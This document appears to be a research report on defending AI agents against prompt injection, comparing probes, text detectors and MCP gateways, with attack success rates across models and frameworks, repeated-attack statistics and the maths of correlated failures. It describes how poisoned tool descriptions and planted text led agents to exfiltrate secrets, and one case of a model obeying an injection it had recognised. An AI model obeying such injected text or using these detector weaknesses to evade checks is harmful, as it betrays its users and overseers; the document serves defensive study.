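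A probe can also perform worse than a much simpler signal from the same model. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on attack-free AgentDojo runs to recognise incorrect tool calls rather than injections. They compared the probes with the model's uncertainty about the words in its call, calculated from its output probabilities. On Qwen2.5-14B, when an attack tried to override the system's instructions, the probe scored 0.431, worse than guessing, and the uncertainty measure scored 0.758. This was the only condition where differences remained statistically significant after correction for 72 comparisons. A provider could give customers these output probabilities without revealing any activations.

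### What a gateway could reproduce

A text classifier can match a probe when it reads the same context and learns from similar examples. An operator can collect the examples even for a closed model. The model's tool calls show whether it obeyed an injection, so the operator could run thousands of attacks through the model's ordinary interface and record which ones worked. The record would go out of date when the provider changed the model, because the new version might resist the old attacks and obey others.

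The context is harder to obtain. Sinha's text classifier predicted commitment from the prompt, which a model gateway receives. Kale and Vishwanath's filter needed only the tool result, but it detected exposure rather than commitment. Neither study tested whether tool results alone are enough to predict commitment, and there is reason to doubt it. If an issue asks for information about the author's other repositories, the MCP gateway receives the same issue whatever the agent's task, but the request may have little effect on an agent that is counting open bugs and much more on one that is updating the credits.

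A probe on the agent's own model still has an advantage when text bypassed the gateway or the host changed it after the gateway inspected it, because the activations come from what the model actually received. The probe also needs less extra computation, since the model has already done most of it.

A good text detector at an MCP gateway may detect exposure nearly as well as a probe of the model's internal states, provided that the operator calibrates it on local traffic. A model gateway could plausibly come close to a probe at detecting commitment, but an MCP gateway would have to do so without seeing the user's request.

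### An experiment on a frontier model

These findings could change with larger models and better text classifiers. The direct comparisons between probes and text used open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters and text classifiers that counted words. A modern language model trained for the task might classify the text much better. But a frontier model may follow only unusual attacks whose wording contains few clues, which would favour the probe. A provider such as Anthropic could test this, since it already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products, according to a September 2026 system card that Kale and Vishwanath cite.

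The deciding experiment would test three detectors on the same attacks against one frontier agent:

- a probe on the agent's activations
- a language model trained to read the agent's full context
- the same kind of language model, trained to read only the MCP traffic

The researchers would train all three detectors on the same record of attacks, including those the agent obeyed and those it resisted. They would then test the detectors on new applications and new kinds of attack. The harmless test items would include copies of the attack items with the injection removed, as well as harmless text that resembles an attack. The researchers would set every threshold in advance using normal traffic, and would let attackers adapt to each detector separately.

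Collecting enough successful attacks to measure a detection rate would take many attempts, because strong models rarely follow injected instructions. In Dong and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average against the three most resistant models. At that rate, getting 300 successes would take nearly 19,000 attempts. With that many successes, a measured detection rate of 90% would be accurate to within about three or four percentage points. A laboratory without access to a closed model could start with Kimi-K3, whose weights are open.

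If the probe caught clearly more attacks than the language model with the full context, internal states would contain information that text detectors can't recover in practice, and only whoever runs the model could provide the best detection. If those two performed equally well and the detector limited to MCP traffic did worse, the gateway would be limited by missing context, which an operator could reduce by also inspecting traffic between the host and the model. If all three performed equally well, an MCP gateway would lose little by reading only its own messages.

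## How much protection comes from the model and how much from the gateway

A gateway's detector protects an agent only from injected instructions that the agent's model would otherwise obey. Even a very good detector prevents few thefts if the model ignores nearly all such instructions, while a mediocre one can prevent many if the model obeys half of them. An operator therefore can't tell from a detection rate alone how much protection a gateway adds.

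### The same attacks on 18 models

For a November 2026 workshop, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models from nine companies. They connected each model to its tools through 11 agent frameworks and, as a baseline, through a plain API with no framework. They count the baseline as a twelfth framework, which makes 9,720 combinations.

In every run, the agent could use two MCP servers. One offered ordinary tools for handling files and sending web requests, and the other supplied the attacker's text. A shared folder held a planted secret. The user asked for something harmless, and the researchers recorded what the agent did.

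Many earlier benchmarks counted an attack as successful once the model had written the harmful call. Shaikh and Montaruli let the tools run and set up a server in the attacker's place to log every request that arrived. They counted an attack as successful if a request reached this server or if the agent sent off a call that served the attacker, such as one that read the planted file. By this measure, 2,113 of the 9,215 runs with a clear outcome succeeded, or 22.9%. The evidence for these successes comes in three strengths:

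| Evidence | Runs | Share of successes | Share of all runs with an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the attacker's server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request reached the server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent sent off a harmful call, but no request arrived | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

The 22.9% thus measures how often agents obeyed. Proven theft was much rarer, but the last row includes 1,067 runs in which the agent called a tool on the malicious server itself. In the test, that server only recorded the call and returned a dummy answer. A real attacker running it would have received whatever the call contained.

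The success rate depended far more on the model than on the framework:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Nine of the 12 frameworks had average rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The plain API was one of the nine, at 25.3%, so the other eight gave almost no protection on average.

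Newer models aren't always more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic's recent models did much better than its previous generation, but Mistral Large 3 obeyed injected instructions twice as often as its predecessor. Recognising an attack didn't always stop a model from obeying it. In four of the ten runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it labelled the text a prompt injection but still made the harmful tool call.

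These rates come from single attempts with published attack techniques. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that a model may resist these attacks partly because its training included similar ones. Fable 5's rate also excludes runs in which the provider's content filter refused the request before the model produced any output. Counting all of its failed runs as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%, but that seems too harsh because nothing is stolen when a request is refused.

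Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP clients and reached a different conclusion, that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all but one of the clients and found that its security outcomes differed from client to client. This shows that the client matters, but not that it matters more than the model, because the test hardly varied the model.

The two findings also conflict less than they seem to. A finished client has approval dialogs and other protections that a framework may leave to the developer. Even among the nine similar frameworks, Llama 4 Maverick's success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points. Such differences mostly cancelled out when Shaikh and Montaruli averaged over all the models.

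### Two accidental protections

Two frameworks had lower attack success rates than the rest, though their developers had not designed them to stop tool poisoning. Attacks succeeded in 16.6% of runs on Pydantic AI, which refuses to register two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool, so 250 runs ended before the model received anything. Excluding those runs, attacks succeeded in 123 of 492, or 25%, the same rate as in other frameworks. A gateway in front of both servers could also reject duplicate names, but this would not stop a poisoned tool with a unique name.

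AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, and none of its requests reached the attacker's server. The models still wrote harmful calls, but the part of AG2 that carries out calls rarely completed an outgoing one. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against choosing AG2 for security, because connecting the tools differently would let the same calls through. They also didn't measure how well the frameworks did ordinary work, so AG2 may fail at legitimate outgoing calls too. Still, the result supports the case for restricting actions, because AG2 prevented theft without detecting any attacks.

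One framework, smolagents, did much worse than the plain API, and attacks on it succeeded 34.4% of the time. It presents tools to the model as Python code instead of structured definitions. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that models trained to resist attacks in structured definitions may not resist them as well in code.

### A cheap scanner and five rejected reports

To find out what a framework could do cheaply, Shaikh and Montaruli built their description scanner, which makes three checks when a server registers its tools:

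| Check | Scenarios rejected (of 45) | Harmless descriptions flagged (of 125) |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns typical of instructions | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 | 9 |

All the useful detections came from the pattern check. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool, for example to recommend it for a related job, which is normal in good documentation. The test is small, but its harmless descriptions came from ten servers, including GitHub's, which makes it a more realistic test of false alarms than many. The scanner missed the attacks placed outside the description, as well as some whose wording its patterns did not cover.

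The scanner resembles the first stage of a gateway, but Shaikh and Montaruli did not test a deployed gateway. A commercial product with a trained classifier and pinned descriptions could do much better, unless its operator leaves those checks off.

Shaikh and Montaruli also sent five vulnerability reports to four organisations, all of which declined to treat the behaviour as a flaw. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that protection against changed descriptions comes from the host reviewing tool calls. LangChain, the most downloaded of the frameworks, replied that its library should pass on what a server sends and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". It closed a second report, about skipped checks on tool inputs, saying the software worked as intended.

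Microsoft's reply concerned AutoGen, a separate project from the AG2 in the test. It pointed out that an attacker must already control the MCP server, and that AutoGen's documentation describes such servers as trusted. deepset, which makes Haystack, similarly said that users should vet a server as they would any other outside service, but it agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

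Each reply is defensible on its own. A developer might reasonably object to a library that silently changed a server's descriptions. But "trusted" is too coarse a label when several servers share one context. A user who trusts a server to add numbers has not agreed to let it redirect email. The label also doesn't help with the GitHub attack, in which a legitimate server returned text written by a stranger.

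If neither the protocol nor the framework checks the text, protection depends on the model and on whatever the operator adds, such as a gateway. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, no model provider contractually guarantees resistance to injection, and any update could change how resistant a model is. An operator who relies on a model's resistance therefore has to test it again after each update.

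### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

A low success rate on a single attempt is less reassuring if the attacker can try many times. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. These figures come from Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark made by the security company Gray Swan.

If every attempt had the same chance of success, p, and didn't depend on the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

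1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001 and n = 100, this is about 9.5%, somewhat more than Anthropic reported. Rounding could explain the gap, since a single-attempt rate of 0.055% would also round to 0.1% and give 5.4%.

Another explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine. The average chance is still 0.1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker has a 63% chance of success in the easy scenario and none in the rest, or 6.3% overall. Extra attempts don't help where success is impossible, so differences between scenarios always make the result lower than the formula gives. An attacker who learns from each failure can raise it again.

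According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan's attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate after 100 would have reached 99%, and that gap is too large to be explained by rounding.

Anthropic has since retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases. The system card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark instead. It contains 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on several models. The table compares the reported rates with the formula:

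| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts | 15 independent attempts, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Claude Fable 5, the most resistant model in the framework study, had an attack success rate of 2.8% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder. The most resistant model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may include such safeguards, so this difference probably didn't favour Claude.

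Other laboratories' documents don't always allow such comparisons. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on its connectors to outside services and reports a robustness score instead of success rates for repeated attempts. Progress seems to be reaching cheaper models. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which is designed for quick, repetitive work.

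Tests that use fixed attacks can still overstate how well a defence works. Adaptive attackers have defeated many published detectors, and Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues' *The attacker moves second* (2025) as a reason not to rely on fixed benchmarks. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks as it runs. In the coding test, Shade had already refined its attacks against earlier models in the same 40 scenarios, and it then made 200 attempts in each. Against Opus 5 with reasoning switched on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded.

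Those successes came from 13 of the 40 scenarios, so a determined attacker got through in about a third of them. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, independently of the others, the successes would have been spread over about 27 scenarios. They were even more concentrated when Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. Shade succeeded at nearly the same rate, in 0.54% of attempts, but only in one of the 14 scenarios. The number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded is more useful to an operator than the average rate, because the operator could fix the weak scenarios or tighten their permissions.

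Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. A model normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier attacks, but a gateway can keep a log and block a source after the first alarm. This works only if the gateway recognises at least one attempt.

An attacker can also reach many agents by planting text on a public page. If 10,000 agents read the page and 0.2% obey, 20 are compromised, even though each agent received only one attempt. The 0.2% is an average over many attacks, so a particular text might compromise no agents or far more than 20.

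### When the model and the gateway fail together

An attack succeeds if the model obeys it and the gateway has missed it. The chance of that is:

P(success) = P(model obeys) × P(gateway misses, given that the model obeys)

The gateway's overall miss rate can replace the last term only if the gateway misses attacks that work on the model at the same rate as it misses other attacks.

Take 1,000 invented attacks, of which the model obeys 20, roughly the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 in the framework study. The gateway detects 90% of the attacks, so it misses 100. The number of successful attacks depends on how many of the 20 are among those 100:

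| Obeyed attacks that the gateway misses | Resisted attacks that it misses | Detection rate | Attacks that succeed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 100 of 980 | 90% | 0 | −0.05 |
| 2 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 90% | 2 | 0 |
| 10 of 20 | 90 of 980 | 90% | 10 | 0.19 |
| 20 of 20 | 80 of 980 | 90% | 20 | 0.43 |

In the last row, the gateway still detects 90% of attacks but prevents no harm, because every attack it catches would have failed anyway. The correlation doesn't have to be high to matter. A value of 0.19 sounds weak, yet it leads to five times as many successful attacks as independent failures would. If c is the chance that the model obeys, m the gateway's overall miss rate and r the correlation between the two failures, then:

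P(success) = cm + r√(c(1 − c)m(1 − m))

With c = 0.02, m = 0.1 and r = 0.19, the first term is 0.002 and the second is 0.008. When both failures are rare, most of the risk can come from the correlation.

The agent's and the detector's failures are probably positively correlated. A polite request that suits its surroundings may look legitimate to both. If developers trained both on the same published attacks, both may miss the same new ones. Where a second language model reviews the text, wording that causes role confusion in the agent might mislead the reviewer too.

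But the correlation could also be negative. A weak model may obey crude attacks that any pattern rule would catch, so the gateway would stop most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The same detector could therefore add a lot of protection to one model and very little to another, even if both models obey injected instructions equally often.

Anthropic's tests suggest how often a second layer misses attacks that would succeed against the model alone. Dividing the attack success rate with safeguards by the rate without them gives the share of these attacks that still get through. The older figures, for Opus 4.5, come from Anthropic's account of its browser defences. The others come from the Opus 5 card and were measured with reasoning switched on.

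| Test | Added safeguard | Success without it | Success with it | Share still getting through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, Opus 4.5 | Old safeguards | 8.0% | 7.6% | 95% |
| Browser, Opus 4.5 | Improved safeguards | 8.0% | 1.4% | 18% |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | Probes on tool results | 7.03% | 2.09% | 30% |
| Coding, Opus 5 | Probes on tool results | 0.56% | 0.18% | 32% |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | Probes on tool results | 0.45% | 0.41% | 91% |
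| Screen control, Opus 4.8 | Probes on tool results | 7.14% | 5.11% | 72% |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | Auto mode | 31.5% | 0.08% | Under 1% |

The share of attacks that get through varies too much for a single figure to describe what a second layer adds. In the coding test, the probes stopped about 70% of the attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.8 but hardly any of those that succeeded against Mythos 5. The Mythos result comes from about 36 successes without probes and 33 with them, so chance could account for some of the difference.

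The improvement also looks smaller when measured by scenario. Probes cut successful attempts against Opus 4.8 in coding by 70%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 23 to 15. That number matters because an attacker with 200 attempts needs only one to work. The drop was larger for Opus 5, from 13 scenarios to 4.

Auto mode did best by far. It combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so it checks what the agent does as well as what it reads. It stopped every attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, though the true share that an attacker could break might still be as high as 2.3%. The attackers had also refined their methods against models, and one who practised against auto mode itself might do better.

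These results don't carry over directly to a third-party gateway, because the safeguards belong to Anthropic. The gateway's position between the model and its tools is less of an obstacle. According to Anthropic's May post, tool calls in Claude Code and Claude Cowork already pass through proxies that can inspect results before the model receives them, and a small, fast model can do the inspecting. A gateway maker could build a similar inspector for tool results, but would have to train it without access to Claude's activations.

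Anthropic says that the two layers of auto mode "fail independently" because one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. Checking at different points should reduce shared failures but doesn't guarantee independence, since an attack that makes a harmful payment look like part of the user's task could deceive both layers. The card's section on prompt injection doesn't report a correlation between the probes' misses and the models' failures. Calculating one would require the probes' miss rates on both the attacks that the models resisted and those that they obeyed.

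Gupta and Tembey's comparison of internal detectors comes closer to measuring the overlap. PIShield did worse on the attacks that Qwen followed, which is the harmful kind of overlap, while Attention Tracker did worse on those that Qwen resisted. The overlap therefore depends on the detector, but both detectors read the model's internal states, so these results don't show how a gateway's text detector would behave.

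In the framework study, Shaikh and Montaruli know which scenarios each model obeyed and which ones their text scanner rejected, but they don't report how many of the 2,113 successful attacks the scanner would have prevented. The share may not be 44%. The type of attack that succeeded most often, at 51.9%, seems to have consisted of a single scenario, which the scanner missed. The scanner also missed a scenario that no model obeyed. Because the test materials are public, other researchers could work out the share by matching the two sets of results scenario by scenario.

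Until someone does, an operator can still compare the effects of changing the model and adding a gateway. In 1,000 attacks like those in the framework study, about 497 would succeed against Nova Pro and about four against Fable 5. If a gateway caught 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed against Nova Pro, about 50 would get through, roughly 12 times as many as would succeed against Fable 5 without a gateway. The gateway would have to catch more than 99% to bring Nova Pro down to Fable 5's level.

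With Fable 5, the same gateway would prevent only three or four successful attacks in 1,000, while raising as many false alarms as before. It would probably prevent more against persistent attackers, whose success rate against Fable 5 is 2.8% after 15 attempts. But an organisation with a highly resistant model has less reason to let a detector that often raises false alarms block its agents' work, and more reason to use the gateway to limit what those agents can send out.
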